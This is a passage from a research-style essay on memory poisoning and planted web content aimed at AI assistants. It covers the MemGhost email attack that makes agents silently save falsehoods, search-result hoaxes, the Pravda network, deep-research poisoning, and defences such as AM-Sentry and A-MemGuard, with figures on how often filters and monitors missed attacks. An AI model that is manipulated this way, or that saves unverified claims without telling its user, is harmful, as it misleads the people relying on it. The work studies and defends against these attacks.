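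*MemoryDojo* provides better evidence for the objection than a test with only five interactions. When the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, the agent followed the planted instruction in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and with the memory system Letta it never did. The effect was smaller for all five systems than in comparable tests without this history.

A full memory therefore reduces the risk per task, but the risk over time may still be considerable. With Memora, the system with the highest rate, the agent followed the instruction in 5.3% of later tasks but at least once in 45% of test runs. A run could include dozens of tasks, so the agent had many chances to follow the instruction.

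These results also qualify the prediction that one false entry in a constantly used memory store affects many decisions. Heavy users give the false entry more chances to affect a decision, but they also add genuine entries that compete with it. The number of affected decisions should therefore grow more slowly than the number of questions, and most slowly on subjects where the store already holds many genuine entries about the user.

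### The model's trust and the user's

All these studies measure how much a model relies on its memory. Their users were simulated, so the results do not show whether people would notice a false recommendation or follow it. In related conversations with GPT-5.5, a planted memory influenced the assistant's answer in 58% of attempts overall. If, for illustration, a person followed half of those answers, 29% of attempts would affect a decision. The true share followed would depend on the person and the advice.

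A careful user may reject bad advice from a model that treats everything in its memory as true, but this caution doesn't help if an agent can act without approval. The agent could send a stranger a copy of an email before the user has a chance to object. Personal agents that read incoming email are especially exposed to attacks such as MemGhost, which plants false memories through messages.

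## False memories planted by email in personal agents

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes MemGhost, an attack in which a single email leads a personal agent to record a falsehood without telling its user. In Rehberger's attacks on ChatGPT, by contrast, the user would have seen a notice that the assistant's memory had changed.

Other researchers were studying similar weaknesses at the time. Das, Piet and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo*, used an email to plant a memory that stayed dormant until the user brought up a sensitive topic. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, studied prompt injection attacks on agents' memory files. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, listed poisoned memory as one of four ways research teams broke AI agents within ten days that July.

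### An agent that reads the inbox alone

OpenClaw keeps its memory in ordinary text files. One describes the user, another holds long-term notes, and others hold notes for each day. The program gives the model some of these files at the start of every task, and the model can edit them as it works, so a note from one task can affect the next.

Sometimes the user asks the agent to check the inbox and reads its summary. At other times the agent runs on a timer, which OpenClaw calls a heartbeat, and messages the user only if something needs attention. It is silent otherwise by design, because someone who wants to know when a share price passes a certain level doesn't want an hourly message saying it hasn't. The agent uses the same memory files in both cases.

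Email is an easy way to reach such an agent because anyone who knows the user's address can send a message. Emails also contain many facts that a good assistant should remember, such as a changed appointment.

An earlier study, *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026), found that OpenClaw's heartbeats shared a session with the user's conversation. Text that the agent read while the user was away could stay in that session and later end up in long-term memory. MemGhost is more direct, because the agent edits its memory while handling the email.

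### How the researchers measured silence

Zhang and colleagues built a set of 108 test cases, used 52 to develop the attack and kept 56 to test it. In each case, the agent used a working mail server to fetch a batch of harmless emails and one from the attacker. In a later session, the simulated user asked a question to which the false memory was relevant. The false memories were invented facts or preferences that could harm, for example, the user's health, finances or computer security.

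The attack succeeded only if the agent saved the falsehood for reuse and the falsehood affected what the agent did in the later session. It failed if the agent's reply disclosed the false memory, mentioned that the agent had saved something, or warned the user about the email. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, judged the results.

For unattended runs, the researchers counted the agent as silent if it produced no text or only the standard signal that nothing needed attention. The judge read all other output, including text that OpenClaw might have filtered out before it reached the user, so the test may have been harder for the attacker than real use.

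The email worked because it presented the falsehood as ordinary information that an assistant would save for its user. The agent then saved it as fact, without noting that its only source was an email. Five cruder attacks adapted from earlier research never got GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 to save a false memory.

### What the agents saved and what they told the user

GPT-5.4 and three cheaper models ran in OpenClaw. The two Claude models ran in an agent that the researchers built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK, a toolkit for making agents. In the results below, full success means that the attack passed all three tests in the same case:

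| Model | Unattended: saved | Unattended: silent | Unattended: full success | On request: saved | On request: silent | On request: full success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 94.6% | 82.1% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 73.2% | 71.4% | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 94.6% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6% | 94.6% | 78.6% | 98.2% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
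| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4% | 100% | 91.1% | 89.3% | 96.4% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96.4% | 87.5% | 75.0% | 96.4% | 51.8% | 42.9% |

Every model was more vulnerable when it worked unattended than when the user had asked for a summary. For most models, this was mainly because they were less likely to mention what they had saved when working unattended.

The silence rate includes cases in which the agent saved nothing, so comparing it with the full success rate shows whether users had any sign of the attacks that the agent resisted. In the unattended runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved the falsehood in 41 of 56 cases. In at least 14 of the other 15, its reply gave some sign of the attack, which fits the open refusals that Pulipaka and colleagues saw from the same model.

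MiniMax-M2.5 exposed the attack only because it tends to include its working notes in its replies. A user who had asked for a summary could often read about the change to memory there. Zhang and colleagues point out that this sloppiness protects users, and that false memories may become harder to notice as agents learn to work without commentary.

GPT-5.4 was also vulnerable in other agents. In unattended runs, the attack fully succeeded 80.4% of the time in NanoClaw and 82.1% in Hermes. Replacing OpenClaw's files with Mem0, which stores memories in a searchable database, made little difference; the rate was 85.7%. Across all the models, false memories about computer security were the least likely to affect later behaviour, apparently because the models' safety training sometimes stopped them from following dangerous advice they had already saved.

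The researchers also tried the attack on Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside text. It saved the false memory 49% of the time and almost always said nothing about it. This figure does not measure whether the memory later had any effect, so it is not comparable to the full success rates above. It corresponds to 53 of all 108 cases, which suggests the test included the cases used to develop the attack. A filter that inspected incoming emails missed 92% of the malicious ones. A monitor that reviewed everything the agent had done missed 93% of the attacks in OpenClaw and 40% in the Claude-based agent.

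### How far the rates carry over

The researchers put the falsehood from each of 200 candidate cases directly into the memory of OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 and kept the 108 cases that changed its behaviour as intended. If the discarded cases would also have failed by email, the unattended success rate for GPT-5.4 across all 200 would be about 47%, not 87.5%. But a real attacker would not choose falsehoods at random either, so 87.5% may be closer to what a determined attacker could achieve.

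Each run also began with fresh memory files, whereas in *MemoryDojo* a fuller memory made agents less likely to follow planted instructions. Zhang and colleagues did not test what happens to a false memory over weeks of use.

Finally, the tests began with the email already in the inbox, so they do not show how many such emails a spam filter would stop. Zhang and colleagues reply that mail systems check whether a sender may use an address, not whether an assistant should believe the message, and that a malicious email can come from a hijacked account or a mailing list. They are right that these checks can't determine what an assistant should remember, but filters could still stop some of the attacks.

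### What silence takes from the user

When the agent saves a falsehood without telling the user, only the model can catch it at that point. The user's first chance to catch it is in a later answer, where it looks like information the agent had all along.

A user cannot endorse or reject an entry they have never heard of. But the missing endorsement would not expose a forgery, because the user would not have endorsed a true note saved overnight either, such as a new departure time from an airline's email. Zhang and colleagues did not count how many genuine notes their agents saved silently, so the study illustrates the third prediction, about past endorsement, without measuring it.

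The lack of a notice probably makes little difference to many users, who would ignore one anyway, but careful users miss a warning they would have read. The study assumes that people don't routinely open their agent's memory files. This is plausible for files that grow every day, but the study did not test it with real users. Anyone who knows where to look can at least read OpenClaw's files.

The researchers tested what happens when a cautious user asks the agent to report what it checked and did. In OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, full success fell from 75% to 1.8%, or one case in 56. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest fall, from 48.2% to 23.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still revealed nothing in a quarter of cases.

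This is a large effect for one extra sentence, but it mostly made OpenClaw report the change to its memory rather than prevent the attack. OpenClaw still saved the falsehood in 67.9% of cases, and it affected later behaviour in 48.2%. The user would have to read the report, recognise the entry as false and remove it, and a plausible update is easy to miss among a dozen routine actions. The researchers also tested the extra sentence only when the user had asked for a summary, and no user is there to ask during a heartbeat.

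An agent that works unattended could also act on a false memory before its user reads anything. For example, the agent might move a hotel booking overnight because a stranger's email had changed the departure time in its notes. The study does not show how often this would happen, because in every test the false memory took effect after a new request from the user.

This case doesn't fit the trust conditions well. Otto accepts an address when he reads it in his notebook, but this user never reads or accepts the note. She has trusted the agent to act for her, as an employer trusts a secretary to handle the post. A note that only the agent reads is hard to count as part of her memory, but it can still leave her without a room for the night.

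### The makers' responses and the spread of personal agents

Zhang and colleagues wrote that, before publication, they would report their findings to the affected developers, including those of OpenClaw and NanoClaw, and to the model providers. Their paper does not mention a reply. In February 2026, before their study, someone proposed on OpenClaw's issue tracker that the software remove heartbeats from the session transcript when they had nothing to report. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* calls this fix incomplete because the agent would still process outside text in the same context as the user's conversation.

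Anthropic has dealt with a separate weakness in memory files that let attackers slip insecure code into software projects, according to a daily.dev summary of a Dark Reading article. The experts quoted there still consider memory files an unsolved problem.

OpenAI warns users that a broad instruction to review their email and do whatever is needed makes it easier for hidden text to mislead an agent, and it recommends specific requests instead. The advice is sensible but hard to reconcile with the appeal of an agent that manages an inbox by itself. OpenAI also aims to design its systems to limit the damage from manipulation even when it succeeds.

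OpenAI's always-on agents, called Dots, appeared on 29 September 2026. They can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. A heading in OpenAI's *Introducing dots* reads "Dots are an extension of you", which is marketing, but it invites the kind of reliance that Clark and Chalmers described. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists safeguards including limits set by the user and a separate check before a dot acts. Such a check might stop a suspicious payment, but it would be less likely to stop an agent from choosing one supplier over another because of a false preference.

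Meta had launched its own agent, Muse, three weeks earlier for people aged 18 and over, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes the agent as secure and private. Muse books, buys and negotiates for its user, and each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, according to Constantin's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (2026). Separate machines help keep users' data apart, but they do not by themselves stop an agent from treating the contents of an email it has permission to read as true.

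Zhang and colleagues tested neither product, so their results may not apply to either. Dots run on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and each has its own computer in the cloud, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). The imitations of ChatGPT and Claude showed that the same model can save nearly every planted memory in one product and hardly any in another.

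Personal agents were nevertheless spreading quickly by late 2026. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That figure does not measure how many of them had connected an inbox or let the agent work while they were away.

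## Web pages written to be retrieved by AI search

Planted content, such as a web page, can mislead anyone whose assistant fetches it to answer a question, even if the assistant saves nothing. A malicious email, by contrast, alters the notes of one person's agent.

### An invented hot dog champion

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain reported that he had changed what several chatbots said about him. Lily Ray, a consultant who helps companies appear in search results, had told him that a single article on almost any website could do this. Germain spent 20 minutes writing a ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first, and put it on his personal website. He based the ranking on a fictional championship in South Dakota. Some of the other journalists were real and had let him use their names, and he made up the rest.

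Within a day, Gemini, ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, were repeating the claim, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Claude did not repeat it. Some answers mentioned that the page might be a joke, but those warnings disappeared for a while after Germain revised the page. He said in On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* that the false answers lasted for weeks.

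The chatbots had almost nothing else to retrieve on the topic. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's search trend data for the topic was a flat line. Google and OpenAI also told Germain that nobody asks this question, which is a good reason not to treat the test as typical. But Germain also found companies using the method on questions people do ask. A supplement maker had got AI answers to dismiss serious health concerns about its product, and a hair transplant clinic in Turkey had influenced answers about which clinic was best. He does not report how many people saw those answers or acted on them.

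Germain later invented some traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping, and Google's AI Overview described two of them as real when the host of Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* searched for them during an interview with him. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider had less success with an article in which she won a later hot dog contest in Paris, as the chatbot still named Germain as champion. Germain suspects his claim had an advantage because the BBC and several blogs had repeated it, even though the BBC article explained that it was false. If he is right, exposing a false claim can make a search system treat it as better supported, but one failed attempt is weak evidence for this.

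Google's answer changed soon after Germain contacted the company. When On Point's host asked the question on air on 27 May 2026, Google's AI Mode, a chatbot version of its search engine, called the story a deliberate hoax and cited Germain. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) links Google's clarification of its spam policies that month to the BBC's investigation. Germain found someone else using the same trick on the day of the clarification. Google released its next spam update in June, according to *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026).

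Ray has since measured how Google treats a commercial version of Germain's page, in which a company publishes a list of the best products and puts its own first. She ran 100 searches about business software. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* that 83% of the Google AI answers citing such a page did not recommend the company that wrote it. A citation is therefore a poor measure of what a planted page achieves, though the page could still have influenced the answer through the competitors it listed. Ray sells help to companies that Google has penalised, so she has a commercial interest in how strict Google appears to be.

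Anyone who asked about Germain's hoax could see the false answer, and Google could correct it for everyone at once. An assistant's private memory lacks this protection, which Sterelny's subway maps share with search results. Germain expects search to lose some of it too, because Google plans to personalise its results so heavily that two people asking the same thing will see different pages.

### The Pravda network

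The best-known dispute about planted web pages concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, run from Moscow, that spread pro-Russian propaganda. The network had published some 3.6 million articles by the time NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported on it in March 2025. NewsGuard argued that the network was "grooming" chatbots by flooding the web with falsehoods, so that the falsehoods would end up in the chatbots' training data or search results.

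NewsGuard put questions based on the Pravda network's false claims to ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity (AIN, *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and other chatbots spread Russian propaganda*, 2025). The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.5% of answers, identified it as disinformation in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2% (The Decoder, *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*). Seven of the ten cited Pravda articles directly, Nukta reported. In a NewsGuard audit the year before, chatbots repeated invented stories from a different network in about a third of their responses (Sadeghi, 2024). John Mark Dougan, a former deputy sheriff from Florida, had created that network of fake local news sites.

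Both audits used questions about known falsehoods, so neither figure is the share of ordinary answers that contain Russian propaganda. Such questions are a reasonable way to look for a weakness, but the results give little indication of how often users encounter it.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much lower rates in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. On 22 April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, running each chatbot four separate times in each city. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned false claims that major news outlets had widely debunked, and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories that no one had debunked.

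Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, almost all of them from Copilot, but only four of those 34 used the site to support the false claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation, but about a third of them presented the Pravda site as one side of conflicting reports, which gave it more credit than it deserves.

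NewsGuard's questions produced 14 of the 34 citations, the obscure Pravda stories produced the other 20, and the widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues take this as evidence of data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a search returns unreliable ones. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda sites should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

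The reply also criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions or its rules for classifying answers, for using obscure questions designed to get around chatbots' safeguards, and for counting claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation as claims they had repeated. The last criticism seems to conflict with the results The Decoder gives, which count debunked claims separately. But without the classification rules, outsiders can't check how NewsGuard distinguished repeated claims from debunked ones.

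The choice of questions does not fully explain the gap between 33.5% and 5%. Each question in the reply received 32 answers, so the five from NewsGuard received 160. Even if all 21 supportive answers had come from those five, their rate would have been only 13%. The rest of the gap must come from NewsGuard's other questions, the six chatbots missing from the reply, differences in classifying the answers, or changes to the products between the two tests.

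The reply also has weaknesses, most of which it acknowledges. It could not rule out that chatbots had made up some of the false answers without retrieving anything. The 416 answers are also weaker evidence than 416 independent answers would be, because they come from only 52 combinations of question and chatbot, and three of the four chatbots nearly always gave the same verdict when asked again.

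A data void explains why an assistant retrieves a bad page, but not why someone wrote it. Alyukov and colleagues grant that a campaign could target such gaps deliberately, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it translates pro-Russian material in bulk whether or not other media have covered the subject. This is a good argument about the network's intentions, but it makes little difference to a reader who gets the false answer whether the publisher filled the gap deliberately or by accident.

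### Planting text where assistants already look

Laboratory work on such attacks began with closed collections of documents. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) got a language model to give an attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time by adding five texts per question to a database of millions. They assumed that the attacker could get the texts into the database. On the open web, the attacker also needs a search engine to return the planted text, and newer studies measure how often that happens.

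Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that run many searches and write a long report with sources. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, the agents kept returning to the same few pages, so running many searches may dilute a single bad page less than expected. For one group of 11 product questions, an agent retrieved the same video every time. Many of the recurring pages were written by users of sites such as Reddit and YouTube, and anyone can add a comment to many of them.

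The researchers tested three open-source agents without touching the real web. They intercepted the agents' search results and added a short text promoting something invented, such as a restaurant. Co-STORM was the most susceptible of the three. The altered page came up in 60.6% of its runs, and the final report named the invented item in 30.7% of all runs, or about half of those where the page came up. According to the paper's main text, the rate of 38% to 51% of reports given in the abstract covers only runs in which the agent received the planted text.

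Results varied widely by subject. When the agents received the planted text, they named an invented roadside assistance service at least two-thirds of the time, but an invented cryptocurrency at most 30% of the time. For questions about weight-loss supplements, hardly any user-written pages came up more than once, apparently because health authorities and similar sources dominated the search results.

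All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model by 2026. The researchers could not run the attack on OpenAI's or Google's research agents without putting false text on the live web, so they only counted those agents' citations. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI's equivalent. OpenAI's agent may therefore be much less exposed, although it could read such pages without citing them.

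A test on commercial products came in October. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, invented a concept that had never appeared on the web and published posts about it through ordinary accounts on public sites. They tested ten AI search services, including ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Perplexity and several Chinese services, and eight cited the posts within seven days. The fastest took a day and the slowest more than five. The researchers included made-up names, phrases and figures in the posts so that they could recognise their own material. In the strongest case, these appeared in 65.7% of later answers.

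None of this required hidden instructions or access to the search services. Of 22 publishing sites connected with sources that AI search often cites, 15 had low or moderate barriers to opening an account and posting. Articles on the researchers' own website went uncited for a week, even after 40 posts. Germain's personal site was cited within a day, perhaps because search engines already knew it. Liu and colleagues say they have not shown that attackers can reliably control answers on whatever subject they choose. Neither their invented concept nor Germain's hot dog contest had to compete with other pages on the same subject.

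AI agents that search and open web pages for themselves seem somewhat less vulnerable to false claims than models that receive all the text at once. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) added pages about invented brands to a collection of 72,039 real web pages. Each false claim came in three versions, from a bare assertion to one that other pages appeared to confirm. The agents endorsed the claims less often than the models did, but they were worse at recognising false evidence when several pages seemed to agree. Agents that had provisionally accepted a claim often still accepted it after checking, so an early mistake in a long piece of research can survive a later check.

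### A gap in the evidence or a deliberate plant

In these newer results, invented claims were most successful where nothing contradicted them and less successful where authoritative sources filled the search results. This supports Alyukov and colleagues' findings on where AI search goes wrong. It also fits the laboratory finding that genuine entries on the same subject can crowd a false one out of an agent's memory.

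But manipulation can succeed even when good sources are available. The web has plenty of material on Mexican restaurants near Austin, Texas, and Co-STORM still recommended one that does not exist, because the planted text was on a page that the agent already used. A data void often makes manipulation easier, so the two are not alternatives, although the reply's title suggests they are.

Firm evidence also shows that people plant such pages deliberately, at least to make money. In China, where more than 700 million people had used generative AI services by mid-2026, companies pay for promotional articles written for assistants to retrieve. *GEOHunter* (2026) maps one network in which the seller publishes these articles through accounts it controls on sites that assistants are known to search. Liu and colleagues bought a similar service for $14. The seller published 13 posts about an invented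 research topic, and within an hour one AI search service had cited a post and repeated details from it. A single purchase can't show how often such services work, but it shows that a customer needs little money and no skill. Moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements told Zhang and colleagues about similar posts there, and changed their rules in response.

The later studies make it more plausible that Pravda's network of 150 sites could get its claims into chatbot answers on obscure subjects, as NewsGuard warned. They don't show that the network's operators were aiming at chatbots, and none measured how often chatbots repeated Pravda's claims in 2026. For the chatbots of spring 2025, the reply's 5% is the better documented figure, because its questions are public and other researchers can repeat the test.

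### Whether people open the sources

Clark excluded Google from the extended mind because people do not accept search results automatically. When he wrote, a search produced a list of pages, and the user had to choose among them and judge their content. An AI search service chooses the pages and combines them into an answer before the user sees any of them. Ray calls this a "one true answer" world. Users can still scrutinise the sources if they open them.

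Most users apparently don't click through to the sources. Participants in the user study of references mentioned earlier seldom clicked on ChatGPT's. Germain told On Point that about 60% of Google searches now end without a click on any website. He told Scientific American that the traffic Google sends to other sites had fallen by as much as 70% for certain kinds of search since AI Overviews appeared. He did not name a study for either figure, and the 60% covers Google searches in general, including those for simple facts such as the time in Tokyo.

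Even a precise click rate would be weak evidence of trust. People may leave without clicking because the answer matches what they already knew, doesn't matter much to them, or seems wrong and they plan to ask someone else. The links can also be hard to use. When On Point's host asked AI Mode about US Supreme Court rulings on voting rights, the only source attached to one side of the argument was a small icon that led to an Instagram page.

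Distrust can stop people from clicking through to sources. Kendra Pierre-Louis, who interviewed Germain for Scientific American, said she had followed links from AI summaries and often failed to find the claim on the page. She could see why people would stop bothering. Click counts don't distinguish people who have given up on the sources from people who believe the summary.

A person may open a source to buy a recommended product rather than to check the claim. Checking is most informative when the source has an obvious interest in the claim. Anyone who opened Germain's page would have seen that the champion had written the ranking himself. A planted comment on a busy forum gives no such clue, since the comments around it may be honest and the reader may have used the site for years.

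To find out whether people treat AI answers as Otto treats his notebook, researchers would have to plant false answers among true ones and record which ones people accept and act on, much as the Waterloo psychologists did with word lists. The click figures can't replace such an experiment, but they do undermine the idea that people routinely check where information on the web comes from. That idea was the main reason for thinking that a web search could not work like a memory.

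People can scrutinise an answer without clicking on anything, by checking it against their own knowledge or comparing it with a second opinion, but this works better for some subjects than for others. Many people would doubt that there is a hot dog championship for technology journalists. If the shop owner turned off her assistant's memory and asked again about accounting software, she would have little reason to doubt a sensible-looking shortlist. Opening the source would probably show her if the shortlist came from one of the vendors, but if it came from a forum post that the vendor had paid for, she could read the whole page and become more confident in it.

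## Defences and what they ask of the user

The shop owner has little chance of spotting a paid forum post or an unseen memory entry by herself. Software can intervene earlier by checking an entry when saving, storing, retrieving or acting on it. Some of these defences require the user to read something and decide. Others run without the user's knowledge, so the user has to rely on the company that built them.

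### Checks before an entry is saved

An assistant could show the user each proposed entry and save it only if the user agrees. The shop owner would have rejected the note about her favourite company at once. Approving entries might not be very tiresome. The 65 people whose ChatGPT memories Dash, Wu and colleagues analysed had about 30 unrequested entries each after at least 90 days of active use, so ChatGPT would have had to ask each person about once every three days at most. An agent that takes notes on incoming email would have to ask far more frequently, and often when nobody is there to answer. Microsoft (2026) points out in *Guarding AI memory* that memory changes usually happen separately from the user's conversation, which makes human approval harder to arrange.

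People can also approve something without knowing what it will change. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, includes memory poisoning (ASI06) in its top ten for AI agents. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), written by a co-lead of that entry, describes MemoryTrap, a weakness that Cisco researchers found in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent would offer to install software that a project needed. If the developer approved, the installation could also alter the agent's persistent memory, which then affected the developer's other projects. In Rehberger's similar attack on Gemini, the user's reply about something else counted as consent.

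Software can block memories prompted by outside text. Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot scans content for prompt injections and removes any it finds before writing to memory. Another check, Task Adherence, compares each explicit memory request with what the user wanted, so a request to save something should stand out if the user had only asked for a summary. Microsoft gives no figures for how many attacks these checks stop or how many wanted memories they block.

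Dash, Ge and colleagues found with MPBench that scanning for prompt injection is a weak defence against plain falsehoods. Torres, Shrestha and Misra got a similar result in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, where they planted memories through emails and calendar invitations. An OpenAI model asked to look for prompt injection caught 85% of the messages worded as orders but only 6% of those worded as information or polite requests. DataFilter, a filter trained for this task, caught none of either kind.

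Their own defence, AM-Sentry, asks a language model to grade each proposed entry and then applies fixed rules to the grades. It has three levels of strictness. At the middle level, the model gives four scores between 0 and 1: how useful the entry will be (*u*), how reliable it seems (*r*), how trustworthy its origin is (*o*) and how close it is to an instruction (*t*). The software combines them into a usefulness score *U* and a risk score *V*:

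$$U=0.6u+0.4r,\qquad V=t(1-o)$$

The software saves an entry only if its usefulness, *U*, is above 0.4 and its risk, *V*, is below 0.6. An untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2. An instruction in that email scores 1 for *t*, so its risk is 0.8 and the software rejects it. A preference scores 0.5 for *t*, which gives a risk of 0.4. The formula gives a plain fact zero risk, whatever its source. If the marketer's note had arrived by email, only a low usefulness score could have kept it out.

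The strictest level uses a checklist of seven questions, including whether an entry could change the agent's behaviour, whether anyone could verify it and whether it contradicts other memories. A second model then looks for signs that the text has manipulated the first. Torres and colleagues tested the defence on five memory systems, each with four models. With no defence, the systems saved about 98% of the planted memories. The middle level still let in at least 71% with GPT-5.4-mini. The strictest level let in an average of 15% with three of the models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that struggled with the checklist.

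These rules made agents only slightly less useful in the researchers' test, a simulated working week in which they had to recall meetings, deadlines and contacts, some of which changed. The agents' answers typically scored 0.01 to 0.04 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, for how closely they matched the correct ones. However, the researchers chose the weights in the formulas by intuition, and their attacker did not know about the defence.

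Sunil and colleagues show that a model can badly misjudge its own memories. Their hospital agent gave each candidate memory entry a trust score from 0 to 1, based partly on whether the entry's code looked safe, fitted the question and produced the right answer. It saved only entries with high scores. The researchers then sent the agent 101 attack queries.

With GPT-4o-mini, all 23 candidate memory entries scored 0.4 or less, so the agent saved none of them, including the legitimate ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it saved 82 of 151 candidates, all with perfect scores, and 54 of those were poisoned. The defence's second filter, which would drop entries scoring below 0.5 at retrieval, would have removed none of the 54. Sunil and colleagues conclude that the scores measured the model's confidence rather than the entry's safety. The scoring performed this poorly even though it could compare the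 agent's answers with the correct ones in the dataset, which an assistant in ordinary use does not have.

Recording where a memory came from lets later checks consider its source as well as its wording, though the memory may still be false. Microsoft wants each memory to carry clear information about its origin. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes a defence called SENTINEL that labels entries by source and tracks what untrusted text has influenced, a method long used in computer security. The tracking is necessary because assistants rewrite what they store. If an assistant summarises a stranger's email and the summary loses the email's label, the stranger's claim looks like the assistant's own note.

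### Reviewing, expiring and deleting entries

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic provide review pages, but users must check the stored entries themselves. These pages don't make the assistant less useful as long as the user keeps the true entries. However, the user has to visit the page and recognise the false entry, and deleting it may leave copies behind, as in *MemoryDojo*.

Employers can do some of this work. In its June 2026 post, Microsoft says that Copilot records memory updates in an organisation's audit logs, where security staff can search for them. Microsoft has said elsewhere that memory actions are missing from the audit log, so the two statements may refer to different records or dates. Microsoft says it wants to trace a memory from the content Copilot read to the answers the memory later influenced. That would make it much easier to find every effect of a bad entry, but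 only for people whose employer has staff to look.

OWASP also recommends letting memories expire if nobody has verified them. The software developer Will Velida, in *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, applies OWASP's nine guidelines for ASI06 to a health-tracking app he built as a side project. His app kept conversations indefinitely, and he calls this its biggest gap. He sketches a fix in which trust in a message falls as it ages. If it starts with a score of *T*, its score after *d* days is

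$$T\,e^{-0.01d}$$

and the app ignores it once the score drops below 0.5. A message that starts at 1 lasts about 69 days. The shop owner's assistant used the marketer's note after a few weeks, so it would have expired too late to help her. A true note about a penicillin allergy would disappear just as fast. Velida's sketch exempts anything a person has verified, which solves the allergy problem but brings back the user's work. It also means that a planted entry becomes permanent if the user confirms it by mistake.

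Removing old entries can make an agent better at its job. *MemGuard* (2026) presents a system that tracks how well each memory has worked, gives less weight to risky ones, and retires those that are out of date or conflict with others. It beat the best earlier memory method in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by 2.4 to 7.9 percentage points. The tests measured ordinary performance on programming and web tasks, not resistance to attacks. The method also depends on checking whether a task went well, which is possible when a program either runs or fails but much harder when a memory records a false preference.

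### Comparing entries when the assistant retrieves them

A false entry may look harmless by itself but lead the model to a different conclusion than the other entries do. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that builds on this idea and requires nothing from the user. When a question arrives, the system retrieves several related memories (four in most tests) and has the model reason from each one separately. It reduces each line of reasoning to a short chain of steps, measures how far each chain departs from the rest and drops any memory whose chain departs too far. It also stores the rejected chains as "lessons" and compares the agent's later plans with them.

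The A-MemGuard paper's abstract reports that the defence cuts attack success by over 95%. This is roughly true of how often the planted memory gets through retrieval on an agent that answers questions about hospital records, where the rate fell from 100% to 2% or less. The share of attacks on that agent that produced the wrong final result fell less, from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and search method. On general knowledge questions, that share fell by only 5 to 19 percentage points. Some of the remaining failures may be ordinary errors, because even without a defence, one agent gave the attacker's result more often than it retrieved the planted memory.

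The defence's drawbacks varied between setups, though Wei and colleagues describe them as minimal. Accuracy on ordinary hospital questions dropped from 83% to 71% in one setup and rose by about one percentage point in another. On general knowledge questions, accuracy improved in three of four setups. The agent also has to reason several times for each question instead of once.

A-MemGuard works only if most of the memories it compares are genuine. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *SAFE-Mem* that when several planted pages made the same claim, that claim became the consensus A-MemGuard checked against. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 36% of the time with three copies of the claim and 68% with five. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* reports the same weakness when an attacker floods the store. Torres and colleagues object that the method does not suit stores of simple facts, where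 there may be no lines of reasoning to compare. The shop owner's assistant had only one note about accounting software companies, so there was nothing to compare it with.

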